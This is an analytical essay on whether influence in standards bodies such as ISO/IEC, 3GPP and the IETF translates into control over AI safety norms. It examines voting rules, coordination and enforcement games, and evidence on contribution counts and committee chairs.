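# Does influence in technical standards bodies give control over AI safety norms?

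## The claim, and the bodies that write standards

Technical standards are documents that set out how to make, test or manage something, so that separate organisations do it the same way. They cover the dimensions of shipping containers, the thickness of bank cards and the protocol by which a laptop joins a Wi-Fi network. Western governments long left industry to write them. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), a report from the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, dates the end of this practice to the 2010s. By then Chinese companies had become prominent in the committees working on 5G mobile networks, and officials elsewhere began to worry that states could use such committees to serve national interests. Officials have since come to worry about artificial intelligence standards too. Many governments and analysts now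 hold that whoever leads the committees will lead the technology and set its rules, including those on safety.

### Three versions of the claim

A Chinese saying that ranks companies in three tiers expresses the idea: the third tier turns out products, the second develops technology, and the first sets the standards. (Trivium China's *China's standards ambition* (2018) has a variant in which the second tier makes brands.) Breznitz and Murphree, in *Shaking Grounds?*, a working paper that draws on more than sixty interviews from 2012, found the belief pervasive among Chinese policymakers and academics. A firm whose technology becomes part of a dominant standard can earn very large returns, while the backers of a losing standard may have wasted their research money. After Sony's Blu-ray defeated Toshiba's HD-DVD, Toshiba licensed its technology to Chinese firms at very low rates to cut its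 losses. The saying is about companies, but Breznitz and Murphree's interviewees readily applied it to the country. A researcher at Tsinghua University told them that China needed its own standards to make market space for Chinese innovations, and that this called for a stronger government role.

American officials have reached a similar conclusion. In a federal plan, NIST (2019), the US standards agency, wrote that American leadership in AI depends on the government taking an "active and purpose-driven role" in AI standards. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) make the fullest recent case in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*. They note that norms and standards for AI are still unsettled, and argue that a country that sets them can solidify its technological lead and keep its companies ahead in world markets. If China's approach spreads, they argue, Chinese developers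 will meet fewer barriers abroad, and American ones will face higher costs and awkward political choices. They add that the spread of cheap Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could entrench Chinese standards even while the United States keeps the most capable systems.

Wong and Fedasiuk's argument is also political. A safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank tests models for "content safety", a category that includes sensitive political subjects such as territorial sovereignty. A country that adopted such a benchmark would also adopt its view of what a safe model is. However, much of what Wong and Fedasiuk describe is United Nations diplomacy and Chinese domestic regulation rather than the work of technical committees. They also acknowledge that China's engagement so far may have been more performance than substance.

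A third version of the claim is not about any particular country. In *Standards for AI Governance*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cihon (2019) proposed using international standards to make AI development safer. He argued that the existing standards bodies already know how to bring experts to agreement and spread the result, and that one of their cybersecurity standards had reached firms in nearly 160 countries. Standards could require AI systems to fail safely. They could also build trust between rival laboratories, because a laboratory's public commitment to a known standard is some evidence of practices its competitors cannot observe. The standards would be nominally voluntary, but treaties, national laws, government purchasing and customers' demands would give them force.

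Cihon thought market forces were too weak to make anyone adopt standards for fundamental research, and he noted that the leading AI laboratories that shared his concerns were "conspicuously absent" from the committees. He argued that influence matters because someone who cares about safety has to be there to draft the standards. Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to take part for national advantage. Both positions assume that standards agreed in committee will later govern what companies do.

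### The sceptical reply

Wilson disputes that assumption in *China Standards 2035 and the Plan for World Domination*. She was Asia policy director of a technology trade association when she wrote it, and China was still preparing the strategy named in the paper's title. "International standards are not required rules, laws, or even norms," she wrote; companies choose the standards that suit their products and change them as the technology changes. On this view, technological leadership begins with research, innovation and skilled people, and a government cannot trick the world's engineers into adopting a standard that works against them, certainly not repeatedly.

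Wilson's legal point is correct, but a voluntary standard can become compulsory once a legislature or a large customer requires it, which is the route Cihon had in mind. Wilson also concedes more than her title suggests. She says that successful contributions help a company's products reach more consumers and markets, but she denies that drafting more standards is enough to shape the next generation of technology.

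A second objection concerns how influence is measured. Officials who worry about China tend to count committee posts and proposals, because these are easy to count. According to the United States Studies Centre, China held 21 leadership posts in ISO's committees and working groups in 1998 and 373 in 2023. Yet members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, still held 84 per cent of such posts in 2023, and China had fewer than would be expected from its output of patents and scientific papers. Nationality is also only a rough guide to whose interests a delegate serves. An American company with offices in London, Frankfurt, Singapore and Sydney could pay for its employees to sit in several national delegations at once.

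The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, goes further. Its *America's National Security Concerns Over China Shouldn't Imperil Its Leadership* (2023) accepts that a chair can shape the agenda and the order of speakers, but denies that this makes the chair's own proposals more likely to pass. ITIF argues that power belongs to whoever submits an early and well-made draft, because that draft sets the direction and scope of the committee's discussion. This is a useful correction to counting seats, but a country that learned to write good first drafts would still have the kind of influence that Wong and Fedasiuk fear.

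### What counts as a standard

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "standard". Under World Trade Organization (WTO) law, as *The 'Standard' in the GATT/WTO TBT Agreements* explains, a standard is a voluntary document on the characteristics of products or their production, and a technical regulation is a mandatory one. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) observes that people working on the most advanced AI systems, by contrast, often leave it unclear what they mean by "standards". Some mean a committee's published text, while others mean any shared expectation about how developers should limit harm, whether it appears in a law, a company policy or an agreement between states. "AI safety norm" is a better name for that wider category, and a technical standard is only one place such a norm can appear.

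Technical standards differ in purpose. An interoperability standard makes separately built products work together. Cihon's example is the telephone, which is worth more to its owner the more people it can reach, so every manufacturer has a reason to join the common system. A safety standard sets a level of protection or a way of managing risk, and products can work well without it. For example, ISO 26262 covers the management of functional safety in road vehicles, but a car whose maker ignored it would still drive on the same roads. The difference matters for AI because many of the properties people want from a safe system don't help it connect to other systems.

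Some standards never go through a committee. A de facto standard becomes common through use in the market, as Microsoft Office did. PyTorch and TensorFlow are examples in AI. Researchers adopted these software libraries because other researchers were using them, which gave the libraries' corporate sponsors a kind of influence over AI development that can't be measured by counting committee seats.

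### Who takes part and who votes

The formal bodies differ in whom they admit, so what a government must do to influence them also differs. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023), an academic study of how these bodies choose their leaders, distinguishes four models: national representation, a partnership that balances commercial interests, a democracy of experts, and an informal group of like-minded experts. ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, all use national representation, but the ITU's members represent states, while ISO's and IEC's mainly represent domestic industry.

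| Body | Who takes part | How it reaches decisions | Who picks the chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC (most product standards) | National members, one per country | Consensus, then ballots with equal votes per country | The secretariat nominates; a higher committee or board approves |
| ITU (telecommunications) | States, with companies as additional members | Consensus, with a vote as a last resort | An assembly of the membership, with attention to geography |
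| 3GPP (mobile networks) | Companies, through seven regional standards bodies | Consensus, with a vote if the chair calls one | Members of each working group, by election |
| IEEE (Wi-Fi, Ethernet) | Mostly individual engineers | Consensus and votes, under each group's own rules | A supervising committee, or the group by election |
| IETF (internet protocols) | Any interested individual | The chair judges consensus, without formal votes | Senior technical managers known as area directors |

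Influence gained in one standards body does not carry over to the others, because each works differently. A government can instruct its own delegates at the ITU. At ISO and IEC it has to work through a national member, which is a private organisation in the United States and a public one in China. In 3GPP, companies such as Huawei, Ericsson and Qualcomm compete, and a state's influence depends on how far it can direct or subsidise its own firms. The IETF expects participants to speak as individual experts, not for their employers. Western companies tend to favour the industry-led bodies, while Chinese companies have found the ITU more open to them. Some African and Asian governments adopt ITU standards as regulatory policy.

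### The life of a proposal

The ISO and IEC procedure shows where participants can influence a standard. If a national member wanted a standard on how AI developers should record failures, the proposal would go to SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee for artificial intelligence. Under the rules in ISO/IEC (2026), the proposer nominates a project leader and should make every effort to supply a first working draft. ITIF considers this opportunity decisive.

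The committee's participating members, the countries that have agreed to work and vote on its business, then have 12 weeks to vote. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of those voting approve it and at least four of them also promise experts, or five if the committee has 17 or more participating members. A country can therefore win the vote and still not get its project because too few members promised experts.

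A working group of experts writes the draft, and the committee circulates it for comment, normally for eight weeks. The chair decides when the members have reached consensus, which the rules define as general agreement with no "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from an important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity, and a sustained objection is not a veto. The national member that runs the committee's secretariat nominates the chair, who has no vote and must set national loyalties aside. Still, the chair has real power in judging whether an objection counts as sustained, and ITIF gives that power too little weight when it dismisses committee posts. Two participating members who disagree with the way forward can force a discussion at a meeting, and losing parties can appeal.

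The draft then goes to a 12-week ballot of all national members, including those outside the committee. To pass, it needs at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are not counted. If 30 participating members and 15 other countries vote, 11 participating members could defeat the draft, because only 19 of the 30 would then support it. Any 12 of the 45 voters could also defeat it, because 12 is more than a quarter of the votes. It is therefore much easier to assemble a group that can block a draft than one that can pass it, and no country can do either alone.

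If the draft passes without technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise, a final version usually goes to a six-week ballot under the same two tests, with no technical changes allowed. On this longer route, the consultation and voting periods add up to 38 weeks, and the drafting takes much longer. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the final stage within 36 months, though they allow one extension of up to a year. *Standards at a glance*, a British guide to the process from the AI Standards Hub, says published standards are usually reviewed at least every five years and that AI standards will probably need revision more often.

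### From a committee seat to a developer's conduct

Publishing a standard does not by itself give control over a technology. The claim has four steps, and each could fail even if the others held.

For the claim to hold, seats, proposals and skilled delegates must first change what a standard requires, despite rivals who also have votes and can read a draft as closely as its author.

The second step is from a standard's text to its effect in the market. Breznitz and Murphree stress that a standard has commercial value only once companies build it into products. The country that shaped it gains an advantage only if its firms hold the relevant patents or make better products. Otherwise, a standard that a Chinese firm drafted could help an American or Korean competitor just as much.

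In the third step, the text of a standard can become part of law. Standards bodies cannot themselves enforce what they publish. But WTO rules require governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, with exceptions, and many governments cite standards in legislation or purchasing contracts. Each government still decides whether to regulate at all, so a committee can supply the wording of a rule but cannot make a government adopt it.

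The last step, from law to conduct, matters most for AI safety. A law that cites a standard has to change how developers train, test and release their systems. Cihon expected this to be harder for practices further removed from an ordinary sale. A buyer can ask for a certificate with a finished product, but has little reason to ask how a laboratory ran its earlier experiments, and few ways to check.

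## Why some standards enforce themselves and others need policing

Companies usually keep to an interoperability standard, such as a network protocol, because leaving it would hurt them, but they may keep to a safety or pollution standard only if somebody checks. Winning a committee dispute over a safety or pollution standard therefore achieves less, because the winner still has to get others to comply.

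### Network effects and switching costs

A product has a network effect when it becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, give the example of a fire that destroyed much of historic Baltimore early in the twentieth century. Fire crews came from as far away as New York, but most of them stood idle because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. A town gains by using the same connector as its neighbours, so nobody has to force it to adopt the standard.

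Switching costs are what a user pays to change from one product or standard to another. Countries with the same household voltage still use different plugs, although some designs are less safe than others. Changing to a common plug would take hundreds of millions of adapters and, in many countries, the eventual replacement of every socket.

According to *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the economics, these two effects can tie whole markets to early choices, even after a more efficient supplier appears. Sellers know that locked-in customers will be profitable later, so they compete for them early with introductory offers and price wars. This competition can be fiercer than competition between compatible products. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis are more sceptical about the harm, and argue that many supposed network externalities (benefits to other users that a buyer ignores) do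 not make markets fail. So a government should not assume that a standard is holding back a better technology just because everyone uses it.

### Choosing a common format

Suppose two blocs must each choose between format A, which Bloc 1 developed, and format B, which Bloc 2 developed. In each cell below, Bloc 1's payoff comes first.

| | Bloc 2 uses A | Bloc 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Bloc 1 uses A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
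| **Bloc 1 uses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If both blocs use A, Bloc 2 would rather they had both chosen B. But if it switched alone, its payoff would fall from 2 to 0, so it stays. Bloc 1 has even less reason to switch. The same reasoning holds, with the roles reversed, if both use B. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium: no player can do better by changing only its own choice. This game has two, and the payoffs alone do not show which will occur.

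A settled format therefore needs no policing. Blocs compete over whose format is adopted, as in much of the rivalry over 5G, and a bloc that can commit early has an advantage because the other's best reply is to follow. The bloc that follows still gets a payoff of 2, compared with 0 if there were no common format.

The payoff of 0 for a mismatch is a strong assumption. If each bloc could earn 2.5 by using its own format at home, Bloc 2 would abandon A and the world would split. *Rational Incompatibility with International Product Standards* (Barrett and Yang, 1998) models how this can happen when a domestic firm that competes with imports has an incentive to depart from the international standard, even for a product with network effects.

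Departing from a standard is even easier when products don't have to connect. In 1986, at the request of Japan's young ski industry, a Japanese product-safety association adopted a design standard that no foreign ski met, on the grounds that Japanese snow was different. Büthe and Mattli recount that the association dropped the standard after the American and European governments began a trade complaint, but by then the season's sales were effectively over.

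### Paying for a safety measure

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to pay for a safety measure, such as a filter on a factory chimney or a slow round of tests before releasing an AI model. Both benefit if both pay, but each saves money by leaving it to the other.

| | Company 2 complies | Company 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 complies** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Company 1 defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

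In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each company does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If Company 2 complies, Company 1 gets 4 by defecting and 3 by complying. If Company 2 defects, Company 1 gets 2 by defecting and 1 by complying. Company 2 faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had complied.

If the two companies then send delegates to a committee and agree on a text that requires the measure, the numbers in the table stay the same, so complying is still not in either company's interest. The text can define what counts as compliance, which an inspector would need to know.

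The American chemical industry tried something close to this with Responsible Care, its trade association's programme of environmental self-regulation. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, concluded that such programmes are hard to keep effective without explicit sanctions. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox reported that, in a sample of 1,500 companies, members had improved their pollution control significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole, after allowing for plant size and type of product. Membership therefore did not guarantee better conduct, though joining may not have caused the slower improvement, because companies with worse prospects may have been keener to join.

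A penalty can change the game. Let *p* be the probability that someone detects and punishes a defection, and *F* the size of the penalty, in the same units as the payoffs. A defector now expects to lose *pF*. If the other company complies, complying is at least as good as defecting when

3 ≥ 4 − *pF*, which means *pF* ≥ 1.

If the other company defects, the condition is 1 ≥ 2 − *pF*, which again means *pF* ≥ 1. The expected penalty must be at least as large as the amount that defection saves, which is 1. If inspectors catch one defection in five (*p* = 0.2), *F* must be at least 5, or five times the saving. If they catch one in twenty, *F* must be at least 20, and if detection is impossible, no penalty is large enough.

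Mistakes by inspectors make the condition harder to meet. If inspectors wrongly punish a compliant company with probability *q*, compliance also carries an expected penalty, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*F* ≥ 1. With *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.1, the minimum penalty doubles from 5 to 10. A vague standard is therefore harder to enforce, because inspectors who cannot tell compliance from defection will punish more compliant companies and miss more defectors.

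The penalty for ignoring a standard can come from legal liability as well as from a regulator. A shop that sells a gas stove without a common safety feature, or a technician who installs such a stove, could be held liable, so both have reason to check for the feature even when the customer doesn't.

Repeated dealings can also deter defection, as a fine does. Suppose the companies play every year, each values next year's payoff at a fraction *d* of this year's, and one defection ends cooperation for good. Complying is then at least as good as defecting if *d* is at least one half, provided each company can see what the other did.

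However, Fearon (1998) points out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states that care more about the future also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because they expect to live with the agreement for a long time. In the format game with *d* = 0.9, for example, a bloc that was sure its rival would eventually give in would accept three years without a common format to get its own, because the extra unit in every later year is worth more than what it loses by waiting.

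Fearon argues that most international cooperation involves both problems. Governments first bargain over which of many possible agreements to adopt, and then have to enforce the one they chose. Crash-test dummies are an example in product safety. American and European regulators require different dummies, so car makers have to run at least two sets of tests. A common dummy would save them money, and they would have little reason to abandon it. But each car maker could still be tempted to spend less on protecting passengers.

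### Five theories of whose rules prevail

Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, argued that states dealing with communications had mostly faced something like the format game. They disagreed over which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which one side can gain only if another loses. Both matched outcomes in the format game are on this frontier. Power decided the choice, and Krasner complained that theories focused on information and monitoring had obscured this. He predicted that rules would change when new technology shifted bargaining power, as he found in telecommunications and radio spectrum allocation. He also found that when power was very unequal, states sometimes ended up without common rules. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the earth from a distance), stronger states did as they pleased.

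Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* (2007) gives a more measurable account of power, tracing it to the size of a government's home market. In a 2007 essay on the book for the online journal Cato Unbound, he named the United States and the European Union as the two great regulatory powers and argued that their agreement is both necessary and sufficient for effective global rules. When changing their own rules would be too burdensome for them, he expects rival standards. This happened with genetically modified crops, where other countries divided between the American and European rules. Smaller states can block action in a universal body such as the ITU, but the great powers can take the matter to another body or create a new one.

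Governments can also agree on rules that require almost nothing. Drezner calls these "sham standards", and Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007), a response to his book, describes them as too loose and ambiguous to have any real effect. In the safety game, a sham standard would let both companies claim to comply while still receiving only 2 each.

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, classify the problems that standards address in two ways. They distinguish network externalities, which produce a coordination game, from ordinary externalities such as pollution, which produce a Prisoner's Dilemma. They also separate physical or technological effects from those that arise when governments make policy. Each of the four combinations, they argue, typically leads to a different mix of private and public governance, at a national,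 regional or global level. The two games suggest that companies can often maintain a common format themselves, but more often need public authority when each would gain by cheating.

Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, studied financial regulation, which the United States and Britain dominated. She assumed that the dominant centre would change its rules to suit itself, and asked whether other countries gain by copying the change and whether their refusal harms the centre. Her four cases cover the possible combinations of answers.

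| Rules on | Do others gain by copying? | Does refusal harm the dominant centre? | How the rules spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | Yes | Yes | Market pressure, with technical help from an international body |
| Money laundering | No | Yes | Political pressure through an international body |
| Company accounts | Yes | Little | Market pressure |
| Sharing information on securities fraud | No | Little | Agreements between pairs of countries |

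American and British regulators agreed on how much capital banks should hold to absorb losses, and central bankers from the G-10 group of rich countries adopted similar guidelines in 1987. Banks elsewhere did not want to look less safe. By 1994, 92 per cent of the 129 countries in a survey reported using a similar method.

Money laundering was much harder to deal with, because bank secrecy attracts business. As more countries give it up, the remaining ones can charge more for it, so the incentive to offer it grows. An American threat to cut foreign banks off from the US payments system achieved little. In 1989 the rich democracies of the OECD set up the Financial Action Task Force, which reviewed its members' laws and publicly named countries that did not cooperate. Simmons concedes that her theory fits the fraud case least well. She expected little harmonisation on fraud, but American regulators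 had made more than 90 agreements by the end of 1997.

Büthe and Mattli argue that a country's influence on international standards depends on how it organises standard-setting at home. ISO and IEC reward those who hear of a project early, take part from the start and present a single position. European countries usually have one national standards body, organised much like ISO. The United States has hundreds of competing bodies, which rely on selling standards for income and share information about international projects only with their own members. Büthe and Mattli therefore predict that European firms will have more influence than equally capable American ones. They do not think Europeans designed their national systems for this purpose, and the good fit may be an accident of history.

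### Evidence that would separate the theories

Büthe and Mattli tested their explanation with a survey in 2001 and 2002 that drew 1,385 responses from firms in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain. Of the European firms, 93 per cent agreed that standards should be developed first and foremost at the international level, against 52 per cent of the American ones. A theory based on state power doesn't predict this gap, because America and Europe were about equally powerful and their firms should therefore have been about equally happy with international standards. The gap also counts against the view that engineers in committee simply find the best technical answer, since American firms would then have had no particular reason to object.

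A simpler explanation for part of this gap is that Europe has many national votes at ISO and the United States has one. But votes do not explain why European firms knew more about standards in development. By the public enquiry stage, the last at which firms could still influence the content, 83 per cent of European firms typically knew about a standard that would affect them, compared with less than 70 per cent of American firms. European firms were also more likely to take part, even after allowing for size, exports and the cost of switching.

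The survey is good evidence that national institutions affect participation, but weaker evidence about who wins, because it relied on firms' own reports and did not trace whose wording survived in disputed clauses. Network effects also mattered little in the five industries, which included chemicals and steel, so market size could still decide the outcome where products must connect.

A country that reorganised its standards system while its share of the world market stayed the same would be a better test. Its proposals should soon succeed more often if institutional fit matters most, but little should change until its market grows if Drezner is right. Comparing one country's record across several standards bodies would also help. Its market is the same size whichever body it works in, so a large difference between its success at ISO and at the IETF would favour institutional fit as the explanation.

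The money-laundering case counts against the strongest form of Drezner's theory. The United States and Europe both backed the new rules, which should have been enough according to that version. Yet more than a decade after the task force began work, Simmons reported that money laundering was still not a crime in much of Asia.

When power shifts but the underlying problem does not, Krasner expects the content of the rules to move towards the stronger side, while Abbott and Snidal's approach gives no reason to expect the type of institution to change. Both could be right, since Krasner is explaining whose rule wins and Abbott and Snidal are explaining who administers it.

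To find out whether a standard enforces itself, a researcher would have to check whether people follow it when nobody is checking, not just count the countries that adopt it. Simmons attributes the spread of bank capital rules to market pressure, but she also noted that it remained to be seen how well countries would apply them, especially in Asia. A government that wants its banks to look safe gains by adopting the rules, whether or not it makes the banks hold the capital. If compliance held up after inspections stopped, the rule would resemble a common format, while a fall in compliance would show that it had depended on inspections.

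## How influence in a committee changes the text of a standard

A company has influenced a standard if the text would have been different without that company. Committee posts and proposals are only indirect evidence of influence. The evidence is better for mobile networks than for most technologies, because 3GPP publishes its rules, its members' proposals and its ballot results. Companies with expertise, staff and allies can change a 3GPP specification, but even the largest contributor has had to settle for part of what it wanted.

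### From a proposal to a specification

Companies join 3GPP through seven regional standards bodies, two of them in Japan and one each in China, Europe, India, South Korea and the United States. A large company can join several times, through different subsidiaries and regional bodies, and each membership can carry a vote. Three main groups divide the technical work. One covers the radio network, another covers the core network and phones, and the third covers the services and design of the whole system. Their working groups do most of the detailed work.

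A project often begins with a study item, in which engineers compare possible solutions, and continues with a work item, which produces the specification. Under 3GPP's working procedures (2026), a new work item needs support from at least four members and approval from one of the main groups. The proposal names a rapporteur, an engineer who follows the technical work and answers questions about it. Any member, including rivals of the companies that proposed the project, may then submit written contributions.

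The working group does more than accept or reject these contributions. *Counting 3GPP contributions — even the "approved" kind — does not measure 5G leadership*, by a vice-president of the American chip designer Qualcomm, describes hundreds or even thousands of small decisions in a single project. An editor, generally an engineer appointed by the chair, writes the agreements into the draft. Once the text is stable, members alter it through change requests. The regional bodies then publish the result as formal standards, and 3GPP urges them not to change the technical content.

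Governments can add an option to a 3GPP specification without winning an argument in committee. If a country or region requires the option by regulation, 3GPP must include it, and under its rules, the technical groups are not to debate whether it belongs there. Governments can also affect the meetings themselves. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* recounts that for a short time in 2019, 3GPP chairs had to make a statement of compliance with American export rules, which restricted the exchange of technical information with Huawei.

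3GPP defines consensus as ISO does. If the members cannot reach consensus, the chair may call a vote, and a proposal passes with 71 per cent of the votes cast, so 30 opponents could defeat it in a ballot of 100 votes. The chair can also declare a working agreement, which lets work continue on the majority's approach while a small minority still objects. The agreement stands unless an opponent challenges it in time, which forces a vote. If fewer than 71 per cent support the agreement, the group has to reverse the changes.

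Votes on technical questions are rare. From March 2021 to May 2025, 3GPP's *Elections and Technical Votes* lists well over 100 elections of officials but only 17 votes on anything else. None of the 17 is labelled as a radio group's vote. Yet the radio specifications account for the great majority of the patents that companies have declared essential to 3GPP's standards, so one would expect the hardest commercial disputes there. Members must be settling those disputes through discussion, or by choosing what to discuss.

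### What a chair can and cannot do

When a 3GPP working-group chair makes a ruling, for example that the members have reached consensus, it takes effect at once. The ruling stands unless 3GPP's coordination group, where the regional bodies hold the votes, overturns it.

The chair also chooses the order of the votes. When members must choose between options A and B, the rules tell the chair to hold a separate vote on each, with the second held only if the first option fails. Suppose 100 members vote, and 60 prefer A and 40 prefer B, but 75 would accept each option. If members support any option they find acceptable, whichever one the chair puts first will win. If B came first, supporters of A could vote against it and wait for the vote on A, but they would have to be confident that A would then pass.

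Other rules restrict the chair. Each question put to members must ask whether to adopt something, so a chair cannot make adoption the default by asking them whether to reject it. A member who suspects bias can have the objection recorded in the minutes and take it to the coordination group. If 30 per cent of the members ask, the group holds a secret ballot on dismissing the chair. Dismissal again needs 71 per cent. Chairs serve two-year terms, and after two in a row they must step aside if another candidate comes forward. Rules added in 2025 also limit how many of a working group's leaders can come from companies based in the same region.

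Officials who control how a standard is interpreted can misuse that power to hurt a competitor. In the early 1970s the vice-chairman of a boiler-safety subcommittee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers worked for the leading maker of a safety device. He and the chairman helped to draft a question to their own subcommittee. The standard did not change, but the chairman's official answer let the company's salesmen tell customers that a rival's product was unsafe, which hurt the rival. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable.

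TruePosition, an American location-technology company, later sued Ericsson and others over the conduct of 3GPP chairs. The governing bodies of 3GPP and its European partner found no conflict between the chair's decisions and their procedures, according to Baron and Kanevskaia (2021) in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*. This finding is less reassuring than a court's would be, because the organisations were judging their own officials.

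### What contribution counts measure

The market-research firm ABI Research published a much-quoted count of 3GPP contributions in 2023, and IEEE ComSoc's *ABI Research* reproduces it. The approval rates below are calculated from its figures.

| Company | Contributions | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 43,753 | 15,266 | 34.9% |
| Ericsson | 36,375 | 11,601 | 31.9% |
| Nokia | 23,112 | 7,553 | 32.7% |
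| Qualcomm | 18,471 | 5,523 | 29.9% |
| Samsung | 16,464 | 3,548 | 21.6% |
| ZTE | 15,291 | 3,415 | 22.3% |
| Intel | 10,770 | 2,151 | 20.0% |
| LG Electronics | 10,139 | 1,396 | 13.8% |
| CATT | 9,792 | 1,934 | 19.8% |
| vivo | 8,367 | 1,205 | 14.4% |
| MediaTek | 7,766 | 1,848 | 23.8% |

Huawei submits the most documents and has the highest approval rate, but that rate is only about two percentage points above Nokia's and three above Ericsson's, so its lead in approved documents comes mostly from submitting more. An earlier count by another firm, Strategy Analytics, ranked the companies differently. According to EU Reporter's *Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia lead in 5G contributions* (2020), Huawei was first in overall contributions, Ericsson in chairs and Nokia in the share of papers approved, so a government could pick whichever measure supported its case.

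Qualcomm rejects even the count of approved documents, mainly because a working group may adopt an idea without approving the paper that proposed it. The group typically marks the paper as "noted" or "not treated", and the idea reaches the specification later in a document compiled by an editor from another company. That company then gets credit for an approved contribution, although its engineer may only have written up what others had proposed.

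Two meetings of RAN1, the working group responsible for the basic design of the radio signal, show the problem with measuring influence by counting approved documents. In May 2022, when companies were proposing ideas for a new release of the specifications, they submitted 2,586 documents. The group approved 21: an agenda, a meeting report and 19 letters to other groups. In March 2019, when it was finishing an earlier release, it approved 103 of 2,348 documents, and 96 of those were change requests, mostly corrections and clarifications. A company could therefore rank first on this measure by submitting minor corrections.

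Qualcomm has an interest in this argument. It submits far fewer papers than Huawei and earns money from patents, so it benefits if people judge companies by the quality of their inventions. But anyone can check the status of these documents in 3GPP's records. The approval rates at the two meetings, under 1 per cent and about 4 per cent, are far below the 28 per cent for all the companies in ABI's table. ABI must have used a broader definition of approval, or counted approvals mostly from other groups and later stages of the work.

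Companies also change how they submit proposals when their contributions are counted. Some used to split one proposal into several documents, until RAN1 limited each company to one contribution per agenda item in 2017.

A more careful approach weighs each change by its importance. *An NLP-Driven Analysis of Technical Contributions and Governance Influence in 5G* (Xu, 2025), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, did this for Release 18, 3GPP's first 5G-Advanced release. Xu used the language model GPT-4o to help label a sample of change requests on a four-level scale of impact, then trained a smaller model to classify the rest. Huawei, Nokia and Ericsson led among companies, and China led by a wide margin among countries. The United States often had more influence through governance roles, such as committee chairs, than its technical contributions would suggest. In Finland, Sweden and South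 Korea, one or two firms made most of each country's contributions.

Xu's scale solves the problem of spelling mistakes but not of authorship, because a high-impact change request can still record an agreement that other companies worked out. The finding about the United States depends on treating posts as influence in themselves, though it does fit the latest elections. Companies headquartered in the United States employ five of the 18 chairs listed by 3GPP (2025). InterDigital has two of these posts and Apple has one, although neither is among the eleven companies in ABI's table.

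Chinese companies also employ five of the 18 chairs. A sixth chair works for Motorola Mobility, an American company owned by the Chinese company Lenovo. Whether China or the United States has more chairs depends on how one classifies him.

### Who becomes a chair

If companies could make their employees committee chairs at will, the number of chairs a company held would be a fair measure of its power. Baron and Kanevskaia tested this by asking whether people become chairs because of who they are or whom they work for. They compared 3GPP, where engineers formally represent companies, with the IETF, where engineers are supposed to speak only for themselves. They collected 310,685 attendance records for 43,209 people, covering 1999 to 2019 at 3GPP and 1994 to 2019 at the IETF. They report 19,022 observations of someone leading a working group, though a table in the same paper gives 17,917.

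Large companies hold more than their share of posts. In 2014–2017 the five companies most active in standards work (Cisco, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and Qualcomm) employed 25 per cent of the people attending 3GPP meetings and 45 per cent of the chairs and vice-chairs. The top twenty companies employed 82 per cent of them. People living in China made up 19 per cent of those attending but 8 per cent of chairs, while people living in Europe made up 34 per cent of those attending and 59 per cent of chairs, which does not fit fears of a Chinese takeover.

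But chairs were also far more experienced than other participants. The average 3GPP chair had attended 113 meetings, twice as many as the average participant, and had more than three times as many recent inventions with patents in the United States, Europe and Japan. To separate the effect of a person's qualifications from that of their employer, Baron and Kanevskaia first compared each new chair with everyone else who had attended in the previous year. At both organisations, experience strongly predicted who was chosen. After they allowed for experience and expertise, working for a leading company made no statistically significant difference at 3GPP, but it still improved a participant's chances of becoming chair at the IETF.

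The second test followed the same people from one employer to another. If an engineer became more likely to win a chair after joining, say, Ericsson, the employer would be a plausible cause, because the engineer's talent had not changed. Baron and Kanevskaia found 5,250 suitable job changes. Because companies might have been hiring people they already expected to become chairs, Baron and Kanevskaia also looked at employees whose company had merged or changed owners, since those deals aren't made to win one engineer a chair. The pattern was broadly the same. Joining a top-five company improved a person's chances at the IETF, though this effect was only weakly significant in the test based on mergers. There was no such benefit at 3GPP.

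This is the opposite of what one would expect from the two organisations' rules. Baron and Kanevskaia suggest that 3GPP openly treats its members as rivals and therefore has rules to balance them, while the IETF relies on individual independence and has no such protection, but their data cannot confirm this explanation. The result for 3GPP is also less certain, because the first test covered only 110 new chairs there, compared with 585 at the IETF, and could have missed a modest effect.

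Even if the result is right, employers may matter a great deal at 3GPP, because someone has to pay for an engineer to attend 113 meetings. Baron and Kanevskaia treat the resulting experience as a personal quality, since engineers keep it when they change jobs, but a rich company can send many engineers to meetings or hire experienced ones from competitors. Huawei has recruited far more people with previous experience of standards meetings than any other company. A government that wanted more committee chairs could probably get them by paying for many years of attendance.

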